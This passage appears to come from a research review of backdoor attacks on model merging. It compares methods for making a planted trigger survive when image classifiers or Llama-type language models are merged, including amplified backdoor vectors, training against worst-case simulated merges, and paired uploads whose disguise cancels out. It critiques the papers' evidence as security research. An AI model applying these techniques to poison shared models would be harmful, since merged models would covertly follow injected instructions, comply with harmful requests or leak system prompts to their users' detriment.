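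Knowledge of the base model can therefore replace most knowledge of the merge when no partner has learned the task under attack. *Backdoor Vectors* repeated the on-task attack in a merge with five other tasks, and the attack succeeded 99.92 percent of the time at a coefficient of 0.2. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the partners' actual task vectors, but there was little room for these to improve the attack. Knowing the base model helps much less when other people's clean models in the merge have learned the same task. With nine such partners and a coefficient of 0.1, the attack repeated in *Backdoor Vectors* succeeded 27.29 percent of the time.

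An attacker can also succeed without exploiting a weakness in the base model. *Backdoor Vectors* describes a way to add several backdoor vectors together, keeping only the changes that share a direction. This strengthens the backdoor without enlarging the whole task vector. In the merge with five other tasks, it raised the success rate of BadNets, which uses an injected trigger, from 2.04 to 100 percent. Accuracy was 65.7 percent, compared with 66.9 percent in the clean merge. Even without knowing which models theirs will be merged with, an attacker can therefore create the surplus assumed to be unlikely in the dilution argument.

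### Limits of the evidence

All of these experiments use CLIP-type image classifiers, and the later papers stay close to the original set-up. *Backdoor Vectors* adapts the code from *BadMerging*, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* uses the same models and most of the same datasets as *BadMerging*. The repetitions show that the results are reproducible, but they provide much less evidence about other kinds of model.

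CLIP suits this attack unusually well because everyone leaves its text encoder, which processes the class names, unchanged. The attacker therefore always knows where the features of a patched picture have to end up. If the partners had also trained their text encoders, merging would move that target by an amount the attacker couldn't calculate. This would probably weaken the off-task attack most, since it aims at a class that the attacker's own task doesn't contain.

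Zhang and colleagues also report that attack success rates fell by around 8 to 10 points on ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models they tested. Their detailed results show that the drop was mainly in off-task attacks. With Task Arithmetic, the off-task rate fell from 96.28 percent on the smallest model to 88.35 on the largest, while the on-task rate fell from 98.14 to 94.53. Blended training helped most on the largest model, where ordinary backdoor training was much less effective.

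Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models are inherently better at classifying pictures with a trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* suggests a different reason. These models divide a picture into small squares before processing it, and the squares in ViT-L/14 are 14 pixels wide. A trigger 22 pixels wide doesn't fit into one of them, which might make an effective pattern harder to find. But the size of the squares can't be the whole explanation, because the trigger is also too big for the 16-pixel squares of ViT-B/16, the middle-sized model in *BadMerging*, and the on-task rate there was 99.19 percent.

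If the robustness comes from scale, these results may overstate the danger for models much larger than CLIP. In the repeated experiment with nine clean partners for the same task, the success rate on ViT-L/14 was 0.10 percent.

Zhang and colleagues expected their approach to carry over to models that generate text, because it depends on features changing gradually with the coefficient, but left this for future work. A CLIP classifier picks one class from a list, and the attacker can compute the representations of those classes in advance, whereas a backdoored language model has to get a series of tokens right.

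## The case that a backdoor can work whatever the merge: language models

A backdoored language model has to get every token of its target text right, whereas a CLIP classifier only has to pick one class. If merging makes the model write a wrong token near the start, it continues from text the attacker never trained it on, and the backdoor may have no further effect.

To write a five-token target on 95 percent of prompts, the merged model must get each token right about 99 percent of the time. For a twenty-token target, it must do so 99.7 percent of the time. The attacker therefore needs a large margin on each token. This calculation treats the errors as independent, which overstates the difficulty when the target is a familiar text. A language model that has written "www.google" will probably add ".com" even without the backdoor, so most of the difficulty lies in the first few tokens.

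Language models make the attack easier in one respect, because they use the same vocabulary for every task. A CLIP attacker who targets a partner's task needs the name of one of that task's classes, but an attacker with a language model can choose one target text and try to make it appear whatever the user asks. *Merge Hijacking* and *RogueMerge*, the two main attempts to build such a backdoor for language models, both do this.

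The language-model backdoors also don't rely on the base-model weaknesses that helped so much against CLIP. Their triggers are arbitrary strings, "MG" and "GoodMagic". In the *RogueMerge* experiments, a clean merged model never responded to the trigger with the target text, so the whole effect has to come from the attacker's changes to the weights.

### Amplifying the backdoor before the upload

An attacker who expects dilution can make the backdoor stronger in advance. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for attackers who only have enough compute for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Developers often use LoRA for language models because full fine-tuning takes so much compute, but the experiments in *LoBAM* all use CLIP image classifiers.

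Yin and colleagues showed that LoRA weakens the attack from *BadMerging*. In a merge of six models, the attack's on-task success rate fell from 98.56 percent with full fine-tuning to 57.33 percent with LoRA, and its off-task rate fell from 98.27 to 35.30 percent. They suspect this is because LoRA changes the weights too little. The straight-line distance in weight space between the base model and the on-task malicious model was 129 after full fine-tuning and 5 after LoRA.

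Their attacker has the base model and a dataset for one task, plus a few pictures of the target class for an off-task attack. The attacker knows nothing about the partner models, their training data or the merging algorithm. From the base model, the attacker fine-tunes one clean model and one backdoored model for the same task, and then uploads

$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

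where $s$ is the strength of the amplification. The difference in brackets is what *Backdoor Vectors* later called a backdoor vector. At a strength of 1, the upload is just the backdoored model.

After the merge, the backdoor vector has been multiplied by $\lambda_{\text{att}} \times s$. With a coefficient of 0.3 and a strength of 3.5, the product is 1.05, so the merged model contains the backdoor vector at about its original size. In an average of six models, the attacker would need a strength of 6 to keep the vector at that size. The backdoor still depends on the coefficient, but amplification lets it work at lower coefficients. Unlike an attacker who enlarges the whole task vector, this one does not enlarge the part for the ordinary task.

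The measured success rates fit this account. Under Task Arithmetic, they rose with the strength and levelled off at a strength of about 3.5 for on-task attacks and 4.5 for off-task attacks. Across three sets of tasks, the full method succeeded on 95 to 100 percent of pictures under simple averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES, and on 71 to 90 percent under AdaMerging. It stayed above 92 percent in Task Arithmetic merges of two to eight models. *Backdoor Vectors* provides independent support, also from image classifiers. Adding a larger multiple of a backdoor vector to a clean model sharply raised the attack success rate and barely changed accuracy.

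Yin and colleagues argue that the amplification must be selective, because multiplying the malicious model by 3 cut the attack's success rate to 0.04 percent. But they multiplied all of the model's weights, including those of the base model, which would ruin almost any network. They did not test the more obvious alternative of enlarging only the task vector. In their main experiments they also measured only attack success, so they don't show how much the amplification reduces the model's ordinary skill. That reduction mattered a great deal when other researchers tried the method on language models.

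### Merge Hijacking

*Merge Hijacking* applies amplification to language models. Its attacker knows the base model completely and can use public datasets, but doesn't know how many other models the merge will include, what tasks they perform, or which algorithm and settings it will use. According to the abstract, the merged model inherits the backdoor when a user merges the attacker's model with "any other models".

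The method has four steps, each aimed at a different part of the problem:

1. The attacker computes a backdoor vector from a mixture of several text tasks, so that the trigger does not depend on any one kind of prompt.
2. The attacker randomly sets part of this vector to zero, preferring to keep the large changes, and scales up the rest to compensate. The aim is to remove changes that contribute noise.
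3. The attacker amplifies the result and adds it to the base model.
4. Starting from this altered base model, the attacker fine-tunes for the task that the upload is supposed to perform, while continuing to train the backdoor.

The last step is the main difference from *LoBAM*. Yin and colleagues add the amplified backdoor to a finished model, whereas here the attacker trains the ordinary skill with the amplified backdoor already in place, so training can repair the damage. When the researchers left this step out, the backdoor still worked every time, but accuracy fell on all three tasks, by as much as 12.4 points. Leaving out the second step reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 to about 33 percent.

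Most of the tests merge three Llama-3-8B models. One judges whether two sentences mean the same, one whether a sentence answers a question, and one whether a tweet contains hate speech. The attacker wants the merged model to answer "merging" whenever the prompt contains the trigger. Under Task Arithmetic, it did so on every such prompt for all three tasks, and under the other three algorithms it did so on 92 to 97 percent. Accuracy on the attacker's own task was 74.4 percent, compared with 77.8 percent in a clean merge, and hardly changed on the partners' tasks. The backdoor also worked every time in merges of up to six models, but its success rate was low when the researchers gave the malicious model a very small share of the merge.

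The default amplification strength was 2. At 3, the backdoor still worked every time, but accuracy on the question task fell from 84.6 to 69.8 percent.

The researchers merged a malicious upload with two published mathematics models based on Llama 3.1-8B, one of them from Nvidia. The trigger then worked on 81.2 percent of the sentence-comparison prompts and 76.8 percent of the prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was as good as in a clean merge. This is stronger evidence than the main results, for which the researchers had trained the partner models themselves, but it is a single merge, and the backdoor did noticeably worse in it. One possible reason is that they had trained their own partners on only 500 examples each, which probably changes the weights much less than the training of a published mathematics model does.

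Some of the paper's numbers may be wrong. In a test with two malicious models in one merge, all six reported success rates match accuracy figures in the paper's table on a defence, which suggests a copying error. The success rates under one merging algorithm are also identical for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, two unrelated base models, on each of the three tasks. Neither problem affects the main results on Llama-3-8B or the test with published models.

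### RogueMerge: preparing for the worst merge

Both attacks above fix the backdoor vector, then make it larger. The attacker never checks whether the backdoor would still work after a merge. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues make this check part of training. The attacker can't know the real merge, but can simulate many possible ones and adjust the upload until the backdoor works in all of them.

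This is a decision under uncertainty, and the method treats the two main unknowns differently. An attacker has some idea of the coefficient, because merge creators tend to use values from a fairly narrow range. The method therefore draws coefficients from such a range and minimises the average failure. The attacker has no comparable idea of the partners, whose combined changes could point in any of billions of directions. For them, the method assumes only that their effect has a limited size, and it prepares for the most harmful effect of that size. In symbols, the attacker looks for

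$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{att}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \leq r} L\big(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \, \Delta_{\text{att}} + \varepsilon\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ measures how far the simulated merged model is from writing the target text, $\varepsilon$ is the disturbance from the partners, $r$ is the largest disturbance the attacker prepares for, and $\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}$ is the average over coefficients.

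Suppose the attacker must choose between two uploads. Without any disturbance, the first gives the target token a lead of 5 points over its closest rival, and the second gives it a lead of 3. The worst disturbance of the permitted size reduces the first upload's lead by 6 points and the second's by only 1. Ordinary training favours the first upload because its undisturbed lead is larger, but the formula favours the second because its target token would still be 2 points ahead in the worst case, while the first's would be 1 point behind.

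At any point in the space of weights, the gradient is the direction in which $L$ rises fastest. The worst small disturbance of size $r$ points in that direction and raises $L$ by about $r$ times the steepness of the slope. The attacker can reduce this increase by finding weights where the slope is gentle, so that the backdoor works about equally well after a small step in any direction. Amplification, by contrast, makes the backdoor larger without making it less sensitive to disturbances.

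An attacker who imitated unknown partners with random disturbances, which would be simpler, would learn almost the same backdoor as one who trained against no disturbances. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. LLaMA-3-8B has 8 billion weights, so a random disturbance typically has about one 90,000th of the effect of the worst disturbance of the same size.

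Real partners are not random in this sense. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between their backdoor's changes and the partners' task vectors averaged −0.01. They conclude that the partners interfere only weakly and therefore think a modest limit is enough. Yet even for just the 60 million weights that LoRA trains, 0.01 is nearly 80 times the typical value for random directions. The partners' effect should therefore lie between the random case and the worst case, and an attacker who has prepared for the worst case has also prepared for this effect, as long as the limit is high enough.

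An attacker doesn't know in advance how high to set the limit on disturbances, but Zhang and colleagues found that the attack stopped improving once the limit passed a certain level. An attacker can therefore choose a high value without seeing the merge. The backdoor needed a higher limit than attacks with less precise goals, as one would expect if an exact text is easy to disrupt. The worst-case calculation assumes small disturbances, but the combined changes from the other models in the merge are much larger than the limit. The method relies on most of those changes having no effect on the backdoor, and only experiments can show whether this is true.

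The method also prepares for small changes in the wording of prompts, since the attacker doesn't know what users will ask, and trains the simulated merged models to remain useful. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues used the same merge in which an ordinarily fine-tuned backdoor had scored 0 percent. Under Task Arithmetic, the new backdoor worked on 100 percent of instruction-following prompts, the type the attacker had trained on, and on 99 percent of prompts from the three partners' tasks. The merged model averaged 132 percent of the base model's performance, compared with 123 percent for a clean merge, so the merge creator would have had no performance-related reason to reject the backdoored model.

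The results were almost the same under the other merging algorithms, but not with every base model. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 73 percent on familiar tasks and 88.7 percent on unfamiliar ones. The paper also reports making merged models follow injected instructions, comply with harmful requests and reveal their hidden system prompts. In the system prompt test, the full method succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with less than 30 percent for training against random disturbances.

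*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, by a separate team, presents a similar design that also trains the malicious model against simulated worst-case merges.

### Why the reported results conflict

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two earlier attacks in the same merge as their own. Merge Hijacking scored 0 percent on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while LoBAM scored 13 percent on familiar tasks and 38.7 percent on unfamiliar ones. Every uploaded model had a working backdoor before the merge. The table compares these tests with those in the original papers.

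| | Yin and colleagues, *LoBAM* | *Merge Hijacking* | Zhang and colleagues, *RogueMerge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | CLIP ViT-L/14, an image classifier | Llama-3-8B | LLaMA-3-8B |
| Models in the merge | Six, for different sets of pictures | Three, for text tasks with short answers | Four, for instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine |
| Attacker's target | One class from a list | The word "merging" | A web address |
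| What counts as success | The model picks the target class | The model outputs the target word | The output contains the exact address |
| Success under Task Arithmetic | LoBAM: 97 to 100 percent | Merge Hijacking: 100 percent | Merge Hijacking: 0 percent; LoBAM: 13 and 38.7 percent; RogueMerge: 100 and 99 percent |

LoBAM poses no real contradiction. Yin and colleagues claimed success with it on image classifiers, where a single comparison decides the outcome, and never tested it on a model that generates text.

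LoBAM's higher figure on unfamiliar tasks is surprising, since a backdoor should do better on prompts like those used in training. The choice of training task may explain it. Zhang and colleagues had to build LoBAM's backdoor vector from a task other than the attacker's own, and they give mathematics as their example. If they used mathematics throughout, the vector was built from one of the three tasks counted as unfamiliar. Each task supplied 100 test prompts, so the backdoor could score 33 percent overall by succeeding only on the mathematics prompts.

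*Merge Hijacking* reports a further test of LoBAM, in which the results varied widely with the model and the amplification strength. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on 0.4 percent of prompts at a strength of 2 and on 100 percent at 3.5. At a strength of 2, it succeeded on about 75 percent of prompts on Qwen-7B and about 87 percent on Mistral-7B. Choosing 3.5 to be safe would make the uploaded model useless. On Llama-3-8B, the uploaded model's accuracy on its own task was 6 percent at a strength of 2 and 0 percent at 3.5, although the task has only two answers and guessing would get about half right. The model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

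*RogueMerge* supports this point. It reports that the LoBAM upload performed its own task at 71 percent of the base model's level, whereas a clean fine-tuned model reached 226 percent. A merge creator who compared the two would not choose the malicious one. Both papers suggest that in language models, an amplified backdoor that was not trained together with the ordinary skill can survive the merge only at a strength that exposes the upload as malicious.

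The conflict over Merge Hijacking is more serious, because both teams used the same base model and both required the target text to appear in the output. Their targets differed in length, and *Merge Hijacking* reports that longer targets lowered the success rate. It attributes this to the partner models' tendency to give short answers, which cuts long targets off. But length alone cannot explain a drop from 100 percent to 0. If the merged model writes a one-token target on all 500 test prompts, its true success rate is very probably above 99 percent, and at 99 percent per token it would complete a five-token address about 95 percent of the time.

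So each token must also have become less reliable, and several differences between the tests could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues trained each partner on 20,000 examples instead of 500, and merged four models instead of three. Their prompts require long answers, which leave many plausible first words, whereas the tasks in *Merge Hijacking* require a short label. They also built the backdoor vector from one task instead of a mixture of four, but this probably matters less, because *Merge Hijacking* still reached about 87 percent with a single task.

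The merge with published mathematics models gives some idea of how much of the gap these differences explain. Those models had received substantial training, and the backdoor still produced its one-word target on 76.8 percent of mathematics prompts. If every token of a five-token address were that reliable, the full address would appear about 27 percent of the time. This is far below 100 percent but well above 0, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

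Some of it may come from how researchers test other people's attacks. Zhang and colleagues kept the original settings of both rival attacks and report that tuning them for each goal brought only marginal gains. Even so, they had much less reason to make these attacks work than to improve their own. In a more extreme case, *Merge Hijacking* reports a success rate of 0 percent for the *BadMerging* attack on language models, both before and after the merge. The researchers had left out the search for a trigger, which is half of that attack. Since the backdoor didn't work even in the uploaded model, this result isn't evidence about merging.

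The zeros in *RogueMerge* are therefore strong evidence against the claim that the *Merge Hijacking* backdoor survives merging with any other models, but they do not refute its results for short answers and lightly trained partners. Running Merge Hijacking with its one-word target in the four-model merge from *RogueMerge* would show how much of the difference comes from the target and how much from the partners. A weakness of the near-perfect rates for both attacks is that only the team that designed each attack has reported them.

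## How much the partner models matter

Knowing the partner models barely helped the attacker in the one direct test, which *BadMerging* (Zhang et al.) ran on image classifiers in its standard merge of six models. The attacker without this knowledge searched for a trigger on the public base model, while the attacker who had the partners' task vectors could search on the model those vectors produce. This knowledge raised the on-task success rate from 98.14 to 100 percent and the off-task rate from 96.28 to 97.93 percent.

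In the paper's notation, the informed attacker receives the partners' sum with the merging coefficients already applied, so the only unknown left in the merging equation was the attacker's own coefficient. An attacker who knew only the number of partners or their tasks would presumably have gained even less in this merge.

But the test would be more informative in a setting where the uninformed attacker often fails. On the largest CLIP model, for example, the off-task rate under RegMean was 78.97 percent, so an informed attacker could gain up to 21 points, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test there. *RogueMerge* does not include a comparable test for language models either.

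### Why the partners might interfere so little

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the low cosine similarity between task vectors for different tasks. For two task vectors $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the changes that the two models make to weight $k$, and $\lVert u \rVert$ and $\lVert v \rVert$ are the lengths of the vectors. Suppose a model has only two weights and the attacker changes them by +3 and +1. A partner that changes them by +1 and +3 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the attacker. A partner that changes them by −1 and +3 has a similarity of 0, because the disagreement on one weight exactly offsets the agreement on the other. Vectors with a similarity of 0 are orthogonal, or at right angles.

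The average cosine similarity of 0.042 in *BadMerging* corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. In *RogueMerge*, the average similarity to the partners' task vectors was −0.01 for the backdoor and 0.006 for an attack that makes the merged model comply with harmful requests. Clean language-model task vectors are also nearly orthogonal to one another. The researchers found that each one's average similarity to the rest of the task vectors in a merge was between 0.02 and 0.04.

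A small similarity limits how much the partners can cancel the attacker's changes. Suppose all task vectors are equally long and all coefficients are 0.3. Three partners, each with a similarity of −0.01 to the attacker's task vector, move the merged model backwards along the attacker's direction by 3 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.009 of a task vector's length. The attacker's own contribution is 0.3, so the partners cancel 3 percent of it. If their task vectors were ten times as long as the attacker's, they would cancel 30 percent. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a value near 0 ensures little cancellation only if the partners' vectors are not much longer than the attacker's.

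### What orthogonality leaves open

Orthogonal changes can still move the merged model far from anything the attacker has tested. If the task vectors of the attacker and $n$ partners are equally long and mutually orthogonal, and every model gets the same coefficient, the sum of the partners' scaled vectors is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the attacker's. With five partners, the merged model moves about 2.2 times as far in directions the attacker did not choose as it does along the attacker's own vector.

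Whether this movement affects the backdoor depends on how the network combines its weights. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, so that its output is $a \times b$ times the input, and both weights are 1 in the base model. The attacker changes only $a$, raising it to 3, and a partner changes only $b$, lowering it to 0.5. The two task vectors change different weights, so their cosine similarity is exactly 0. The attacker's model triples its input, but a merge of both at full strength multiplies it by only 1.5, because the partner's change to $b$ halves the output.

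One experiment in *RogueMerge* suggests that something like this happens in real models. The researchers kept the attacker's coefficient fixed and drew the partners' coefficients from different ranges. The backdoor's success rate was 99.3 percent with partner coefficients between 0.2 and 0.3, 99 percent between 0.3 and 0.4, and only 85.5 percent between 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying a vector by a larger number does not change its direction, so the cosine similarities were the same throughout.

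Direct cancellation probably explains very little of this drop. If the vectors are equally long, raising three partners' coefficients from 0.3 to 0.45 cancels another 0.0045 of a task vector, which is equivalent to lowering the attacker's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.2955. The researchers report that the attack remained effective when they lowered that coefficient to 0.25. They attribute the attack's resilience to the partners' limited effect on the attack direction, but the drop at high partner coefficients shows that the partners also affect the backdoor in ways that cosine similarity does not capture. The merge creator has some reason to avoid such high coefficients, because the merged model's average performance fell from 132 to 128 percent of the base model's.

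The image experiments show more directly what kind of partner matters. When Zhang and colleagues tried their triggers on merges of the partners alone, the on-task trigger did better than the off-task one by 33 to 48 points, depending on the merging algorithm. They attribute the gap to the car classifier, the only one of the five partners trained on a task under attack. The gap may also be partly due to the attacker knowing less about the car task when searching for the off-task trigger.

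To predict whether a partner model will interfere, an attacker therefore needs to know what the partner has learned to do with the pictures under attack, which the angle between the two task vectors doesn't show.

### The number and mix of partners

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of models in the merge. The table shows the attack success rates in percent, with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task.

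| Models in the merge | Partners added at this step | On-task | Off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cars | 100 | 97.22 |
| 4 | Scenes, satellite images | 99.89 | 97.29 |
| 6 | Traffic signs, pets | 98.14 | 96.28 |
| 8 | STL10, ImageNet100 | 92.52 | 93.78 |

The coefficient stayed at 0.3 throughout, so the partner models must have caused the decline, not dilution of the attacker's changes. The backdoor still worked on more than nine in ten pictures, but the share of on-task failures rose from 1.9 to 7.5 percent in the last step.

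Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of tasks, but the last step also changed the kind of partner model. STL10 and ImageNet100 both contain pictures of animals and everyday objects, so they are much closer to CIFAR100 than satellite images or traffic signs are. A model trained on them may partly repair the weakness in the base model that the on-task trigger exploits. The off-task rate, which concerns pictures of cars, fell by only 2.5 points in the same step.

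Another test in the paper fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues merged three different sets of six models, with on-task success rates of 98.14, 99.48 and 96.28 percent. Going by the order in which the paper lists the tasks, the set with the lowest rate is the only one that includes STL10. Differences of two or three points between single merges are weak evidence, but both tests suggest that related partners do more damage than unrelated ones.

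For off-task attacks, the mix of partners hardly mattered. The average success rate over the attacked tasks was between 97.5 and 99.7 percent in the three sets. Zhang and colleagues also built four new tasks, each combining the target class "Acura RL" with random classes from other datasets. They trained a partner on each task and merged each partner with the same malicious model. The attack succeeded on 95.8 to 97.6 percent of pictures, so the attacker did not need to know which other classes the partner had learned.

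The language-model experiments cover fewer partners. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues added models one at a time for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions, medicine and coding. With all five tasks, the merged model complied with 63.8 percent of harmful requests, down from 88 percent with fewer tasks. They say the backdoor is also robust to the number of tasks.

They also compared three sets of four models and found almost no difference in the attack's success. But any two of the sets share three models, including the attacker's. The second set replaces the first set's mathematics model with a coding model, and the third replaces the first set's medical model with the same coding model. The result is some evidence that the attack still works when one partner model is replaced, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the attack is "agnostic to the set of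 benign task vectors".

In a more demanding test in the same paper, the attacker wanted the merged model to comply with harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues added a partner model trained to refuse them. Under Task Arithmetic, the merged model still complied with 76 percent of requests like those in the attacker's training data and 67.7 percent of others, compared with 3 and 18.3 percent in a clean merge. They did not test the backdoor against a comparable partner, such as a model trained to ignore unexplained words in a prompt.

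### Several models for one task

Some merge creators combine several models for the same task to get one that performs it better. In such a merge, every partner has learned the task under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by merging image classifiers with simple averaging and with RegMean. As they added models, the success rates of older backdoors quickly dropped to zero. The success rate of their own attack also declined but stayed above 90 percent.

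The attacker here knows more than the paper's description of the threat suggests. The attack algorithm takes the type of merge as an input, because its search for the trigger uses the base model in one type and a clean fine-tuned model in the other. So the attacker, who is supposed to know nothing about the partners' tasks, must decide before uploading the model whether the partners will perform the attacker's own task.

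This fact may help an attacker more than the partners' exact weights would, because adding a single clean CIFAR100 model stopped a trigger found on the base model from working on most pictures. The informed attacker's advantage of less than two points was measured in a merge where the attacker had guessed the type correctly. *BadMerging* does not report what happens after a wrong guess.

The result above 90 percent does not hold in every merge with same-task partners, since *Backdoor Vectors* reports a much lower success rate with nine of them. The attacker's preparation for same-task partners and the way the researchers trained those partners might each explain part of the difference. An attacker could also try to avoid the guess by searching for a trigger that works on both the base model and a clean fine-tuned model. Such a trigger would be harder to find than one for either model alone,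 and *BadMerging* does not include this search.

### Partners missing from these experiments

The published tests leave out several kinds of partner that an uploader might meet:

- **Closely related models in a mixed merge.** A merge creator might combine two instruction-following models with one for mathematics. In the language-model tests of *RogueMerge*, every partner covers a different task from the attacker's, so no partner has learned its own way of answering the prompts on which the attacker trained the backdoor.
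- **Many more models.** The largest merge of different tasks in *BadMerging* contains eight models. With 30 equally long, orthogonal partners, the partners' sum would be about 5.5 times as long as the attacker's scaled vector, compared with 2.6 times in the eight-model merge. A larger collection is also more likely to include a model for the attacked task.
- **Models that are themselves merges.** Their task vectors mix several skills, some of which the merge creator may not know about. Such a partner could even contain the attacker's model already. If an earlier merge included the malicious task vector with a coefficient of 0.3, and the new merge gives both that merged model and the original upload a coefficient of 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. The attacker would gain strength without having done anything.
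- **A second attacker's model.** *BadMerging* and *RogueMerge* both assume exactly one malicious model. *Merge Hijacking* does include a test with two, but its figures appear to be copying errors.

It is hard to predict whether two attackers would help or hinder each other. Backdoors faded when Arora and colleagues averaged several backdoored models, but those backdoors were not designed to survive merging. Backdoors that are designed for it may behave differently. *Backdoor Vectors* found that backdoors of the *BadMerging* type change the weights in similar directions, so two attackers who used this method could reinforce each other by accident. If they happened to choose the same trigger for different targets, however, at most one could succeed on any given input.

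### Attacks that require particular partners

Some researchers assume instead that the attacker supplies the partner models. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeBackdoor, a training method that suppresses a backdoor in several uploaded models and makes it appear when someone merges them. The reported attack success rates are no better than random guessing before the merge and close to 100 percent afterwards. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar attack, TrojanMerge, which has no trigger. Each uploaded model keeps most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the merged model loses much of it.

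The attacker in these designs doesn't need to know anything about other people's models, but must predict that a merge creator will choose the prepared models together. If a merge creator has a 1 in 100 chance of picking each of two uploads, and the choices are independent, the chance of picking both is 1 in 10,000. An attacker could improve these odds by presenting the models as complementary, such as a medical and a legal model from the same developer. In a joint project where each company contributes one model, two companies would have to conspire to supply both.

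The mathematics of TrojanMerge shows what else the attacker has to predict. Let $W$ be the change that, when subtracted from certain weights, removes the model's refusals. The attacker subtracts $W + D$ from one model and $W - D$ from the other, where $D$ is a disguise that keeps each model safe on its own. If the merge creator averages the two models with shares $x$ and $1 - x$, the total change subtracted from the merged model is

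$$x(W + D) + (1 - x)(W - D) = W + (2x - 1)D$$

With equal shares, the disguise cancels out and only the harmful change remains. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, 80 percent of the disguise remains. Li and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in their tests. When they merged two Mistral models, 84.8 percent of answers were harmful when one model had a share of 0.6, and 46.9 percent when it had a share of 0.9.

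The attack also needs the merge creator to apply the combined task vector at close to full strength. The attack had little effect when Li and colleagues multiplied that vector by 0.4 or less, and became much stronger at around 0.6. Where they did not specify the merge settings, they searched for the ones that produced the most harmful answers, but a real attacker can't choose the merge creator's settings.

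Every merge in Li and colleagues' experiments contains two models, both prepared by the attacker. If someone added a clean third model and averaged all three equally, the disguise would still cancel out, but the harmful change would shrink to two thirds of its intended size. With two clean models added, it would shrink to half. If the merge contained only one of the prepared models, the disguise would not cancel out. They tested none of these cases, so their results don't show how well the attack would work in merges that include models the attacker did not supply.

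### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how much knowing about the partners helps an attacker by comparing the success of attackers who differ only in that knowledge. One would know nothing about the partners, another would know how many there are, another their tasks, and another their exact weights. All would use the same attack method, base model and amount of computing power. The researchers would then merge each attacker's upload with the same partners, keeping the attacker's coefficient fixed so that changing the number of partners did not also change the dilution.

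The choice of partners would matter most. They should be models that other developers have published. Some merges should combine models for unrelated tasks, some should combine models for related tasks, and some should include several models for the attacker's own task. The number of partners should range from two to dozens. Some of these merges must be hard enough that the uninformed attacker often fails, because otherwise the informed attacker has nothing to gain. Another attacker should receive the weights of models that are not in the merge. If that attacker did as well as the one with the right weights, the benefit would come from practising on realistic merges. Anyone can do that with public models, so keeping the actual partners secret would not protect against the attack.

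## How much the coefficients, the algorithm and the base checkpoint matter

Besides the partner models, the merge creator chooses the merging coefficient for the attacker's model, the merging algorithm and the checkpoint to build on. Backdoors designed for merging still work under most of the choices researchers have tested. But the tests cover a limited range, and there is especially little evidence on low coefficients.

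### Coefficients inside the expected range

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues varied the malicious language model's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.4, and the attack did slightly worse at the lower end. Since the attacker trains with coefficients that merge creators commonly use, the test mainly shows how the attack performs at coefficients the attacker expected.

Raising the partners' coefficients instead cut the backdoor's success rate by about 14 points. The success rate of the attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests fell by only about 8 points, from 74 to 65.8 percent.

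Neither test combines a low coefficient for the attacker's model with high ones for its partners. Someone merging four models who considers the attacker's the least important might give it 0.25 and the others 0.45. Each value lies within a tested range, but the combination might weaken the backdoor more than either change alone.

*Merge Hijacking* tests a merge of three models whose shares add up to one, so lowering the attacker's share raises the other two. When the attacker's share falls from a third to 0.2, each of the others rises from a third to 0.4. The backdoor still had a high success rate at 0.2, but it failed at much lower shares.

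*LoBAM* (Yin et al.) did not vary the merge creator's coefficient. Its closest test was a simple average of six models, in which the attack succeeded at a coefficient of one sixth. But the attack amplifies the backdoor vector by a chosen factor between 4 and 10, so the merged model still contained the vector at 0.67 to 1.67 times its original size.

### Coefficients near 0.1

Zhang and colleagues claim that coefficients near 0.1 are rare because the model would contribute too little. They neither test this claim nor cite a source for it, and their performance figures support it for one skill but weaken it for three others.

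For instruction following, the base model scored 20.3, the specialist model 45.9 and a clean merge with coefficients of 0.3 scored 29.7, so the merge kept 37 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. If the gain is proportional to the coefficient, a coefficient of 0.1 would leave a gain of about 3 points, and the merge creator would have little reason to include the model. But for mathematics, the base model scored 53.6, the specialist 60.0 and the merge 60.5. The merge also slightly outperformed the specialists in multilingual questions and medicine. For these skills, a merge creator could perhaps use a much lower coefficient and lose little, especially if the other models in the merge help with the same tasks.

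*Merge Hijacking* provides some support for the claim. When the malicious model had a very small share of the merge, the merged model's accuracy on the attacker's task was close to chance. A merge creator who tested that task would probably raise the share or drop the model.

Simple averaging is still an exception, because nobody chooses the coefficient with any one model's contribution in mind. Averaging just five models gives each a coefficient of 0.2, below the range tested in *RogueMerge*.

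A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger cannot work at every coefficient. It has no effect at a coefficient of 0, and very small changes to the weights have very small effects on the output, so it must fail below some positive coefficient.

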